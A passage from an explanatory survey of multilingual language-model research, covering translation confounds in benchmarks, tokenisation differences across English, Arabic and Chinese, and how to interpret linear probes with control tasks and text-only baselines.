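A study that only translated English questions would report that the model scores 8 points lower in Arabic (82 against 90), while one that used independently written questions would report a 10-point gap (80 against 90).

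With all four scores, a researcher can separate three effects. The two English scores average 82 and the two Arabic scores 81, so the language of presentation is worth 1 point on average. Questions in their original language average 85 and translated ones 78, which puts the cost of translation at 7 points. The English-written questions average 86 and the Arabic-written ones 77, so the English set is 9 points easier. The two reported gaps are sums of these effects:

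translated questions only: 90 − 82 = 1 + 7 = 8

independently written questions: 90 − 80 = 1 + 9 = 10

Both studies would attribute the gap to Arabic, though the language has little to do with it. A third study that translated the Arabic questions into English would find that the model did 6 points better in Arabic.

Artetxe and colleagues produced real scores of this kind for English and Spanish. They asked Spanish speakers to write 2,490 new pairs in the style of XNLI, then paid professionals to translate them into English. XLM-R scored 90.5% on the English-written pairs and 85.5% on their Spanish translations. It scored 81.0% on the Spanish-written pairs and 77.5% on their English translations. The same arithmetic gives an average advantage of only 0.75 points for English and a loss of 4.25 points from translation, with the Spanish-written set 8.75 points harder. Comparing the English-written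 pairs with their translations alone would have suggested a gap of 5 points between the languages, and comparing the two independently written sets would have suggested 9.5.

The "cost of translation" is the advantage of asking a question in the language in which it was written. Poor translation produces such an advantage, but so do separate stores of knowledge. If a model learned a fact about Egyptian history only from Arabic text and keeps it in an Arabic store, the model will fail to answer even a flawless English translation of the question. The 7 points could therefore partly reflect knowledge that the model does not share between languages, which is what a study of shared representation is trying to detect.

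A researcher can separate the two explanations by translating the Arabic questions into English and back, then comparing the model's accuracy on these versions with its accuracy on the originals. Any loss comes from translation, since the facts and the language are the same. The researcher can also check whether the advantage is larger for local facts than for arithmetic, as it would be if the model stored knowledge separately for each language.

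### The language of the questions and of the framing

Prompts often mix languages, for example when a developer's English instructions surround an Arabic question. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, a study of cultural values, Asseri and Asseri (2026) varied the language of the instructions and the language of the question independently. They tested JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV receives a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer, without writing any text.

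The questions were 24 items from the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire about matters such as work, authority and family. JEV answered as 12 imaginary Saudis and 12 matching Americans, and the researchers combined its answers into scores on six dimensions, including individualism and respect for hierarchy. They then compared the average difference between its Saudi and American answers (**d**) with the difference between the published scores for the two countries (**h**). Each is a list of six numbers, and the measure was:

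share = (**d** · **h**) / (**h** · **h**)

A share of 100% means that JEV's answers changed as much as the published scores do, and in the same direction. A share of 0% means that they did not change in that direction. The framing was the instruction to answer as a particular person, such as a young woman from Saudi Arabia.

| | English questions | Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|
| English framing | 103.5% | 71.6% |
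| Arabic framing | 97.2% | 70.2% |

Switching the questions to Arabic lowered the share by 29.5 points on average, while switching the framing lowered it by 3.9 points, which is small enough to be consistent with no effect. An English-speaking and an Arabic-speaking user could therefore get noticeably different answers about the same imaginary Saudi, mainly because of the language of the questions.

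But Asseri and Asseri point out that they can't separate the effect of Arabic from the effect of the translation's wording, because all the Arabic questions came from one official translation. The wording is a plausible cause, because the difference between Saudis and Americans almost disappeared on two particular statements, one about avoiding having two bosses and one about never breaking an organisation's rules. Testing several independent translations would help to settle this. If the difference shrank by a similar amount in all of them, the language itself would be the more likely cause.

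A lower share also doesn't necessarily mean a less accurate answer. In the study's main set-up, JEV's full patterns of differences in English and Arabic were about equally far from the published one. The published scores are only a rough benchmark, because they come from different periods and unmatched groups of people.

### Hidden states of translated sentences

Researchers who compare hidden states usually need matched sentences, and translation is the obvious way to get them. Translations preserve meaning, but they also keep names and numbers in the same sentences, long sentences usually stay long, and questions remain questions. The digits may be identical too, since Chinese and much Arabic text use the same ones as English.

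These regularities can make a model's representations of two languages look alike. For example, if a model's hidden states recorded only whether a sentence contains a number, then 100 English sentences, 50 of them with numbers, would form two groups, and their Arabic translations would form two matching groups. CKA, which measures how similarly the sentences are arranged in the two languages, would be 1, its maximum, even though the model represented almost nothing of what the sentences mean.

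A real model represents far more than surface features such as names and numbers, so we need to measure how much of a high similarity score comes from them. One useful control pairs sentences that share names and numbers but differ in meaning, such as "Turing was born in London in 1912" and the Arabic for "Turing's parents left London in 1912". If similarity is as high for a set of these pairs as for true translations, it depends mostly on surface features. Researchers can also ask English and Arabic speakers to describe the same photographs, which gives texts with related content but no common source sentence.

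Artetxe and colleagues compared translated text with original text, but they measured the models' answers rather than the similarity of hidden states. The two studies of Arabic varieties described below measured that similarity, but only on parallel sentences, which have the same meaning in every variety. None of the three studies shows how similar the hidden states for English and Arabic would be if people had written the sentences in each language independently.

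### Which Arabic

The choice between translated and independently written prompts often determines the variety of Arabic. Formal translations are usually in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), while Arabic speakers often write online in dialect. "What do you want?" is ماذا تريد؟ in MSA and عايز إيه؟ in Egyptian Arabic, and the two share no words. A comparison of translated and independently written prompts can therefore become a comparison of MSA and Egyptian Arabic. To avoid this, researchers can ask the writers to use MSA or have the English prompts translated into dialect.

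Models often reply in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) even when prompted in dialect. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) tested whether they also convert dialect into MSA internally. It used parallel travel sentences in MSA and 25 city dialects to measure how strongly the hidden states for each variety resembled those for every other. If MSA were an internal standard, the hidden states for all the dialects should resemble those for MSA especially strongly. Instead, each variety had close to an equal share of the resemblance, about 1/26 or 3.8%.

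The model's representations of the dialects overlapped heavily. Clustering the hidden states produced groups that matched the dialects much less well than such groups match distinct languages. A probe could still identify the right variety for 15 to 25% of tokens, compared with 3.8% by chance, so the model keeps some record of the dialect.

This is reasonable evidence against a strong detour through MSA, but the test could have missed a weaker one because it pairs tokens by their position in the sentence, and dialects can differ in word order and number of words. The same test did detect a pull between distinct languages, so it can detect large effects. The main results come from two older models, BLOOM and mGPT, with smaller checks on three others, and Sallouh and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

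*From FusHa to Folk* (Khalak, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) compared a model trained on MSA with models trained on particular dialects, all of them small encoders, which analyse text but don't generate it. When the MSA model and a dialect model were given the same sentence, the CKA between their hidden states was always below 0.8. It was lowest when the MSA model was given the MSA version and the dialect model the dialect version. The meaning was the same in each case, so a change of variety was enough to lower the similarity. Because the comparison is between models, it can't show how far two varieties share representations within one model.

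Khalak and colleagues' probes suggest that how much the variety of Arabic matters depends on the task. On dialect text, the Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) model identified parts of speech and names fairly well, but it was usually weaker than the dialect models at telling positive from negative opinions. The researchers attribute this weakness to idioms, spelling and forms of negation that are absent from MSA. An MSA result about grammar is therefore more likely to hold for dialect than one about tone or attitude. A monitor for hostile or harmful Arabic messages also needs testing on dialect prompts, since a test in MSA alone could miss the phrases people use.

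## How tokenisation differs across the three languages

Tokenisers split text differently across languages, even when the prompts have the same meaning. A tokeniser may keep every word of an English question whole but split the words of its Arabic translation into several tokens. This can affect how well the model answers, and it complicates any comparison of hidden states, because each hidden state belongs to one token.

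### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Developers build most tokenisers with byte-pair encoding (BPE). Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and most Chinese characters three. BPE usually starts with the 256 possible bytes as its vocabulary. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replaces the pair with that token throughout the sample. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

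Suppose the sample contains "the" ten times, "then" four times and the Arabic word من ("from") three times. The first three merges are:

| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 14 | th |
| 2 | th + e | 14 | the |
| 3 | the + n | 4 | then |

If the developer stops here, "the" and "then" are single tokens, but من still takes four, one for each byte. Three more merges would make it a single token. In the same way, learning a vocabulary mostly from English produces merges mostly for English.

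*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Its tokeniser split the common Arabic word لماذا ("why") into five letters and the character 言 ("speech") into three bytes. Yet it had a single token for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", probably a piece of code from an online shop.

Arabic word structure adds to the difficulty. BPE may learn مدينة ("city") as one token, but longer forms such as وبالمدينة ("and in the city") are rarer and more likely to stay split into several tokens. A tokeniser of this kind also cannot isolate the root k-t-b shared by كاتب ("writer") and مكتوب ("written"), because other letters separate the root's consonants and a token is always an unbroken string.

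Chinese has thousands of characters, and each needs two merges to become a single token, so rare characters often remain as bytes. But common strings of several characters can become single tokens.

The question about Turing shows how much depends on the merges:

| Sentence | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Alan Turing born? | 27 | 27 |
| 艾伦·图灵出生在哪里？ | 11 | 32 |
| أين ولد آلان تورنغ؟ | 19 | 35 |

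Without merges, Arabic text would take only 30% more tokens than English. The gap was much larger in early tokenisers because their merges shortened English far more than Arabic.

### Counting tokens

The simplest measure is tokens per word. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports 1.22 to 1.26 for English across 11 tokenisers, including those of Llama 4, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3. But a written word can hold more meaning in one language than in another. If a tokeniser split the Arabic word وبالمدينة into "and", "in", "the" and "city", it would use four tokens for one word, while English would use the same number for four words. Arabic would then have four times as many tokens per word, even though both phrases took four tokens.

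Tokens per word hardly works as a measure for Chinese, because a researcher first has to decide where the words are. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) divides the number of tokens by the number of characters for Chinese and by the number of words for other languages. If a tokeniser splits the six characters of 研究生命起源 ("study the origin of life") into three tokens, that is half a token per character, but one token per word if the phrase is counted as three words.

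A better measure is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in its English translation:

ratio = tokens in the Chinese or Arabic version / tokens in the English version

This doesn't require anyone to define a word, but it does depend on the translation. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) used the same tokeniser on two Brazilian Portuguese versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found ratios of 1.22 and 1.15.

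Some tokenisers also replace text they cannot encode with an "unknown" token, which can make a language appear to need fewer tokens than it does. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that T5, an older Google model, encodes Chinese five times more efficiently than English, and suggests that this is because its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters. A likelier explanation is that the tokeniser replaces whole stretches of Chinese with single unknown tokens. Petrov and colleagues left Chinese out of their results for Flan-T5, which uses the same tokeniser, because it failed to encode more than 10% of the characters.

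### From GPT-2 to current tokenisers

Petrov and colleagues measured the ratio on FLORES-200, a collection of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences translated into 200 languages. Câmara used 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4 uses the cl100k tokeniser, which o200k succeeded in 2024.

| Tokeniser | Chinese | Arabic | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.21 | 4.40 | Petrov and colleagues |
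| cl100k | 1.91 | 3.04 | Petrov and colleagues |
| cl100k | 1.70 | 2.72 | Câmara |
| o200k | 1.13 | 1.19 | Câmara |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.90 | 1.39 | Câmara |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 1.39 | Câmara |

The two Chinese tokenisers use fewer tokens for Chinese than for English. Older tokenisers built for a single language also use fewer tokens for that language than for English. Petrov and colleagues found that English took 1.83 times as many tokens as Arabic in ArabicBERT, and 2.60 times as many as Chinese in the Chinese model RoCBert.

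The amount of training text in each language is only one cause of differences in token counts. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, trained tokenisers on parallel text in many scripts, so each language contributed the same content. Token counts still differed at vocabulary sizes from 5,000 to 50,000. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) attributes most of the remaining differences to how a tokeniser's design interacts with features of the language. Letting tokens run across spaces reduced the differences substantially.

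*Language Equality has a Price* used the o200k tokeniser to count tokens for GPT-5.4, but its ratio of 1.19 for Arabic comes from one formal text. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026) compared ten short requests in English and MSA, including "Give three synonyms for the word fast" and أعط ثلاثة مرادفات لكلمة سريع. GPT-4.1, which uses the same tokeniser, averaged 7.1 tokens per request in English and 11.5 in MSA, a ratio of 1.62. Mistral-7B, an older open model, had a ratio of 3.94. Ten requests are a small sample, but the gap between 1.19 and 1.62 suggests that a tokeniser does not have one fixed ratio for Arabic.

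Developers of Arabic models have tried to reduce fragmentation further. *RightNow-Arabic-0.5B-Turbo* (2026) describes adding 27,032 Arabic tokens to the vocabulary of Qwen2.5, which reduced tokens per word from 2.18 to 1.80 on a 368-word sample. Fanar, another Arabic-focused model, is the only one of the seven compared in *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) whose tokeniser explicitly takes account of morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words.

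### How early layers assemble words

When a word is split into fragments, a model has to combine them into a meaning before it can do much with the word. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the state at the first fragment of لماذا can't yet represent "why". The whole word is available only from the last fragment onwards.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) gave models words made up of several tokens and tested whether they could recover the original tokens from a single hidden state. They concluded that early layers combine fragments into word-level representations, and that models have a kind of inner dictionary larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary.

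*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traces how 12 models assemble a word from its fragments. In an early layer, some attention heads, which move information between positions, pass a weak signal from the preceding fragment to the last one. The layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, then combines that signal with the last fragment. Most of this happens in the first 6 to 30% of layers, or about the first 2 to 10 layers of a 32-layer model. A single direction in the early hidden states predicts whether the assembly will succeed. Given one success and one failure in natural text, it ranks the success higher 97% of the time.

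These tests used English words of two to six tokens. Results for Arabic could differ because the fragments of an Arabic word often include separate grammatical words. In the small models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, layers up to the third were still reassembling Arabic words, even though the tokeniser was trained on equal amounts of all five languages.

### How long the wording remains visible

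After a model combines tokens into a word, its hidden states still contain information about the original tokens. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify the input token from the hidden state at each layer. The probes did very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the model. They partly recovered in later layers, then did worse again near the output. The decline in the middle shows that a simple linear probe has trouble identifying the token there, but the information may still be present.

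Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether hidden states reflect meaning more than wording. Each test item had an original sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that reused most of the original's words. For "The cat is on the white chair", the paraphrase might be "A white chair has a cat on it" and the distractor "The white cat is on the chair". A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Failures occurred at all depths of the models and were most common around the middle, where the token was also hardest to read.

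A middle layer can obscure the exact tokens without organising sentences by meaning, which is an important caution for the concept-space view. However, the study used only English. Word overlap could also bias comparisons between languages. English shares many written words with French but very few with Arabic or Chinese, so French and English hidden states could look more alike than Arabic and English ones partly because of spelling.

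### Distortions in internal comparisons and how to avoid them

Researchers often take the hidden state at a word's last token. In English, "their house" ends with "house". In Arabic, the same phrase is one word, بيتهم, which a tokeniser may split into بيت ("house") and هم ("their"). Comparing the last tokens then compares "house" with "their". Researchers can address this by matching positions according to the text the model has processed, such as the end of the whole phrase in both languages or the question mark at the end of a translated question.

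Averaging over all the tokens in a sentence causes a different problem, because words split into more tokens get more weight. Suppose "Turing left London" is three tokens in English, but its Arabic translation has four tokens for Turing and one for each of the other words. Turing contributes a third of the English average and two thirds of the Arabic one. Researchers can correct this by pooling by word, which means averaging the tokens within each word and then averaging the words. This requires a word segmenter in Chinese, and in Arabic researchers may need to separate attached particles first.

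Rizwan and colleagues found that averaged states generally distinguished paraphrases from distractors better than the last token's state did, so avoiding averages altogether is not a good solution.

The same layer may also be at a different stage of the computation in each language. If the model has assembled an English word by layer 4 but its Arabic equivalent only by layer 7, comparing the two at layer 4 will understate how similar they eventually become. Researchers can instead compare every English layer with every Arabic layer, or use the best layer for each language. They should choose the layers on one set of sentences and report the result on another, because the best of the 256 layer pairs in a 16-layer model will look good partly by luck.

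Tokenisation can even distort the scoring of answers. A researcher who records only the probability of the answer's first token gets a clear result for "London" if it is a single token. If Arabic splits لندن into ل and ندن, the first token could begin thousands of other words, and ل is also the preposition "to". A first byte of 伦敦 would be even less informative. Studies that ask which language a model "thinks" in face the same difficulty. The remedy is to score the whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

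p(لندن) = p(ل) × p(ندن given ل)

If a model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.6, and the second a probability of 0.5 given the first, the whole answer has a probability of 0.3, not 0.6. Answers with more tokens tend to have lower probabilities, so it is best to compare each answer with alternatives in the same language, such as other cities if the answer is a city.

Researchers can control for token count. They might check whether the hidden states for Arabic questions and their English translations are less similar when the Arabic names are split into many tokens than when each name is a single token. Names split into many tokens are usually rarer too, so researchers would also need some measure of how often each name occurs in the training text.

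### Token counts and accuracy

A language with little text on the web gets few merges, so its text takes more tokens. The model also has less text from which to learn the language's grammar and facts. Token counts and accuracy would therefore be correlated even if splitting words into more tokens did no harm.

Fragmentation can directly harm performance. Ahia and colleagues found that long token sequences left less room for worked examples in ChatGPT, which could then read only 4,096 tokens at a time. In Telugu, an Indian language, most test items left no room for even one example. This was a disadvantage because examples generally improved ChatGPT's performance. The lack of room matters much less for short questions in current models, which can read far longer prompts.

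To measure the effect of tokenisation, researchers have to train models that differ only in their tokenisers. They can train every model on the same number of tokens, but then models with more efficient tokenisers train on more text. Or they can train every model on the same text, but then some train for fewer steps. *TokSuite* (2025) trained otherwise equivalent models of about a billion parameters on the same number of tokens, and attributes the differences in their performance to tokenisation. Its training languages included Chinese but not Arabic.

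### Experiments that change only the tokeniser

The most direct evidence on shared representations comes from *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026). The researchers trained 39 models with a billion parameters each, some on one language and others on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. The tokenisers all had 64,000 entries but were trained on different numbers of languages (419, 20, 5 or 2). Those trained on fewer languages had more of their vocabulary available for Arabic or Chinese.

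They then measured how often the hidden state of a translated sentence was closer to that of its true translation than to that of any other sentence, in both directions. This measure doesn't allow for a rotation between the languages, so it is closest to level (d), the same directions. Better vocabulary allocation substantially raised the score in layers 0 to 8, whereas layers 9 to 15 scored highly with any tokeniser. It also made correct answers to factual questions readable in earlier layers. Someone comparing only early layers could therefore mistake the effect of a poor tokeniser for a lack of shared representation.

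The improvement was less consistent for Chinese, whose score fell when the tokeniser went from five languages to two. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a relatively small set of characters already covers most Chinese text, so extra vocabulary goes to multi-character strings, which help less.

They also tested whether the languages used the same neurons, the single units inside a layer, to recall a fact. They found the 100 most important neurons for the fact in each language and switched off each set separately. To allow for neurons that help with facts in general, they subtracted the damage from switching off neurons for a different fact:

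sharing = (damage from the other language's neurons − baseline) / (damage from the language's own neurons − baseline)

If the other language's neurons reduce the answer's log-probability by 5, the language's own neurons reduce it by 8 and both baselines are 4, sharing is (5 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.25. Replacing the 419-language tokeniser with the two-language one raised sharing from 0.10 to 0.33 for Arabic and from 0.34 to 0.56 for French, but hardly changed it for Chinese. Tokenisation therefore explains a good deal of the low sharing in Arabic, but almost none of the difference between Arabic and French, which was 0.24 before the change and 0.23 after.

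Some of these gains could reflect better models, since the improved tokenisers also let the models train on more text. When von Rad and colleagues compared training checkpoints of similar quality, about three quarters of the effect on hidden-state similarity and roughly half to two thirds of the effect on shared neurons remained.

But the greater similarity did not help the languages learn from each other. The researchers measured this by comparing a model's prediction error (its loss) after training on one language with the error after adding English:

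transfer = (loss with one language − loss with both) / loss with one language

Von Rad and colleagues compared models trained with and without English, keeping the number of target-language tokens the same. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German and slightly harmed Arabic and Chinese, and this order was the same with all four tokenisers. Average transfer ranged from −0.19% to −0.69%, and the tokeniser had no clear effect. In these models, poor tokenisation doesn't explain why English helps languages in its own script more. It's uncertain whether that holds for much larger models, since each configuration was trained only once and on at most 30 billion tokens.

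*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) compares how well models of 1.27 billion parameters, trained with 54 different tokenisers, predict text in 31 languages. Its main measure is bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode a text divided by the text's length in bytes. Lower values indicate better prediction. The choice of tokeniser changed this measure in every language by more than the chance variation between training runs. Leaving Chinese out of the tokeniser's training sample raised bits per byte for Chinese by 0.264, the largest increase for any language and three times that of Korean, which had the second largest.

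Differences between languages accounted for 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte. But the measure itself varies with the script, since a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter one, so this figure doesn't mean that tokenisation causes only 0.6% of the gap between languages. Meister and colleagues recommend also reporting bits per sentence on translated text, which holds the content fixed. On that measure, Bengali and Tamil were more sensitive to the tokeniser than Chinese was.

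Meister and colleagues' results also cast doubt on some of the earlier correlations between token counts and performance. Within a language, models whose tokenisers produced fewer tokens tended to make better predictions. After the researchers adjusted for how much text each model was trained on, this relationship was significant in only one of four versions of the analysis.

More vocabulary did not always help. When Meister and colleagues gave the largest share of the tokeniser's sample to Tamil, which had very little training text, the model's bits per byte on Tamil worsened, rising by 0.267, or by 0.14 when the model saw no document twice. They suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn what the extra tokens meant. The bilingual models in von Rad and colleagues' experiment saw as many Arabic tokens as English ones, so they had plenty of text for learning the new Arabic tokens.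 A commercial model trained on far less Arabic than English might gain less from the same change.

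## Probes trained separately in each language

A wrong answer in Arabic can have several causes, so researchers also look for the information in the model's hidden states. To test level (b), they train one probe on English hidden states and another on Arabic ones, then compare how well each predicts the same property. The comparison is hard to interpret because the scores also depend on the probe, the text and the labels.

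### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states distinguish true statements from false ones. The researcher collects statements such as "The city of Lyon is in France" and "The city of Lyon is in Peru", runs each through the model without changing its weights, and saves one hidden state per statement. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which turns a hidden state h into a probability:

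p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights w form a list as long as h, and b is a constant. The product w · h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. Adding b gives a total, which σ converts into a probability between 0 and 1. If h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the probability is about 82%, so the probe labels the statement true.

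Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The learned w is a single direction in the space of hidden states. A linear probe succeeds only if true and false statements lie mostly on opposite sides of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction.

Researchers also have to choose which token position and layer to probe. Many studies use the last token because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only that position has access to the whole statement. However, tokenisation can make the last token a different kind of unit in each language. Researchers usually train a separate probe for every layer, and should choose the best one using held-out examples.

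Finally, the researcher tests the probe on statements left out of training. Accuracy on the training statements is meaningless because each hidden state has 2,048 numbers and there are only 1,200 training statements, so some w almost always fits the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

### Selectivity

A probe can score well on held-out data by learning the task itself, without the model representing the answer. For example, a probe trained to label parts of speech can memorise that "London" is a noun and label it correctly in new sentences, even if the hidden states record only which word is present.

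Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word occurred. "London" might always be a verb and "the" always an adjective. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They then defined:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

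The experiment used ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on English parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can also learn curved boundaries, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the MLP could have reached its score largely by memorising words.

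Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which raises a probe's accuracy without implying that the layer represents grammar better.

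The same can happen between languages. Consider these invented results for a part-of-speech probe:

| | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 70% | 22 points |
| Arabic | 84% | 64% | 20 points |

The gap is 8 points in accuracy but only 2 in selectivity, because the English probe was also 6 points better at memorising arbitrary labels. Memorising them doesn't depend on how the model represents grammar, so most of the accuracy gap could come from English words being easier for the probe to recognise.

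Selectivity also has a problem when used to compare languages. A probe can't memorise a word it never saw in training, so the highest possible control score depends on how often words repeat. Arabic attaches particles and pronouns to words, so more of its written forms are rare. If 90% of English test words and 80% of Arabic ones occurred in training, and there were ten equally common labels, the highest expected control score would be 91% in English and 82% in Arabic. This could explain some of the lower Arabic control score in the example, and selectivity would then make Arabic look better than it should. Researchers can separately report scores on words that occurred in training.

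*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task because it always gives a word the same label, whereas in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal probe for the control task would only memorise each word's label, so the task may be too unlike language to be a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that needs a complicated rule or many examples scores worse on this measure, even if its final accuracy is the same.

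### Baselines that see only the text

Random labels are a less useful control when each example is a whole sentence. Sentences rarely repeat, so even a powerful probe trained on shuffled labels will usually do no better than chance on new ones. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used probes to predict which of ten emotions a description expressed. The shuffled-label control scored 10.6%, against 10% for chance, and the best probe scored 63.6%, which looks like very strong evidence that the model represents emotions.

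But a classifier without access to the hidden states scored 54.6%, only 9 points below the probe. It used TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs in it, with less weight on words that are common in all texts. Most of what the probe could predict was already available from the words, and hidden states naturally reflect words such as "furious" or "weeping".

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats both a text-only classifier and always choosing the most common label. This rule is a sensible minimum for comparisons between languages, because a property can be obvious from the words in one language but not in another.

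Researchers can also choose examples whose wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B predicted all three labels correctly on 60.5% of these queries, compared with 35.9% to 38.6% for three text-only baselines. A result like this is better evidence than a high score on ordinary examples.

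### An early comparison of 16 languages

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on five small Qwen and Gemma models in 16 languages, including Chinese but not Arabic. The two tasks were to classify statements about the locations of cities as true or false, and hotel reviews as positive or negative. All the non-English text came from Google Translate. The probes used the last token's hidden state, with 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing.

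These are the accuracies on the city statements for four of the languages:

| Model | English | Chinese | Indonesian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 90% | 70% | 69% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 96% | 75% | 87% | 41% |
| Qwen-7B | 99% | 88% | 97% | 50% |
| Gemma-2B | 98% | 69% | 95% | 53% |
| Gemma-7B | 99% | 76% | 99% | 76% |

Li and colleagues conclude that probes decode truth more accurately in languages with a lot of text. They found that probe accuracy in those languages rose substantially with depth, peaking at about layer 11, while in the others it stayed flat or rose only slightly.

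Chinese doesn't fit the first conclusion well. It has far more text than Indonesian, but the probes did much better in Indonesian in four of the five models. In Gemma-7B, Chinese was level with Hindi and below Burmese (81%), though Li and colleagues class Hindi and Burmese as low-resource. One possible reason is that Indonesian spells most foreign city names as English does, while Chinese writes them in characters. That can't be the whole explanation, because Turkmen and Hawaiian also use the Latin alphabet and scored between 41% and 76%.

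Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. The Burmese probe for Qwen-0.5B was right only 33% of the time. Guessing on about 300 test statements would rarely score below 44%, so this probe had learned something systematically wrong. That could happen if each city appeared in one true and one false statement. A probe that memorised "Lyon, true" from the training set would then mislabel "Lyon is in Peru" in the test set. If so, the way the statements were split between the two sets lowered the score for any language in which the probe relied on city names, possibly including Chinese. Keeping both statements about a city in the same set would remove the problem.

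The study had no control task and no text-only baseline. This is a bigger problem for the hotel reviews, where a single word such as "terrible" reveals the answer, than for the city statements. No single word shows whether Lyon is in France, and a score of 99% in English is hard to explain unless the hidden states relate cities to countries. The models are also old and small, so the study is weak evidence of how decodable Chinese is in current systems.

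### When the text alone beats the probe

*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (Kokot and Poelman, 2025) provides the clearest Arabic result. Kokot and Poelman trained probes to distinguish yes-or-no questions from questions such as "Who left?" in seven languages, including Arabic and English but not Chinese. The model was Glot500-m, an encoder trained on 511 languages. They averaged its hidden states over each question and used MLP probes at each of the 12 layers. For comparison, they trained text-only classifiers on TF-IDF features of the same tokens.

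| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common type | 71.4% | 50.0% |
| Text only, logistic regression | 90.9% | 83.6% |
| Text only, decision trees (XGBoost) | 97.4% | 80.9% |
| Best probe | 85.7% | 97.3% |

The best probe beat the best text-only classifier by 13.7 points in English but trailed it by 11.7 points in Arabic, the only language in which a text-only classifier did better. Kokot and Poelman suggest that this is because Arabic often marks yes-or-no questions with the particle هل, so a classifier that detects this word needs little other information. Russian also has a question particle, but its probe did better than the text-only classifiers, so a particle alone does not explain the Arabic result.

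The Arabic probe's score is no evidence that the hidden states contain anything about question type beyond traces of هل. A score of 97% would not have been much better evidence, since the particle alone would explain it. The probe scores alone therefore don't show that the model represents question type fairly well in Arabic and better in English. Chinese often marks yes/no questions with the final particle 吗, so a Chinese probe would need the same comparison.

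The result also doesn't show that the model fails to represent Arabic questions. The model receives هل as input, so the information is present at the start. Averaging over all the tokens may have diluted it, or the probe may have learned poorly from the 1,116 Arabic questions. The second possibility is plausible because Kokot and Poelman also trained the entire model on the task, and it reached only 74.1% in Arabic, barely above the score from always giving the most common answer. To find out whether the model represents more than the particle, a researcher could test the probe on Arabic yes-or-no questions that don't contain هل.

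The selectivity scores exaggerate the difference between the languages. Kokot and Poelman divide the gain over the control by the control's accuracy:

Arabic: (85.7 − 71.4) / 71.4 = 0.20

English: (97.3 − 50.0) / 50.0 = 0.95

A perfect Arabic probe would have a selectivity of only 0.40 against its control, while a perfect English probe would have a selectivity of 1. The Arabic decision trees, which use only the text, had a selectivity of 0.83 against their own control, which scored 53.2%, but would have had 0.36 against the probe's control. The trees still do better than the probe, but by much less than their selectivity of 0.83 and the probe's 0.20 suggest.

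The problem also arises outside Arabic. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes to identify the kinds of step in models' written reasoning. The probes beat text-only classifiers overall in all three models, but the classifiers were slightly better at identifying steps that break a problem into parts, because models tend to introduce these with stock phrases.

### Language identity

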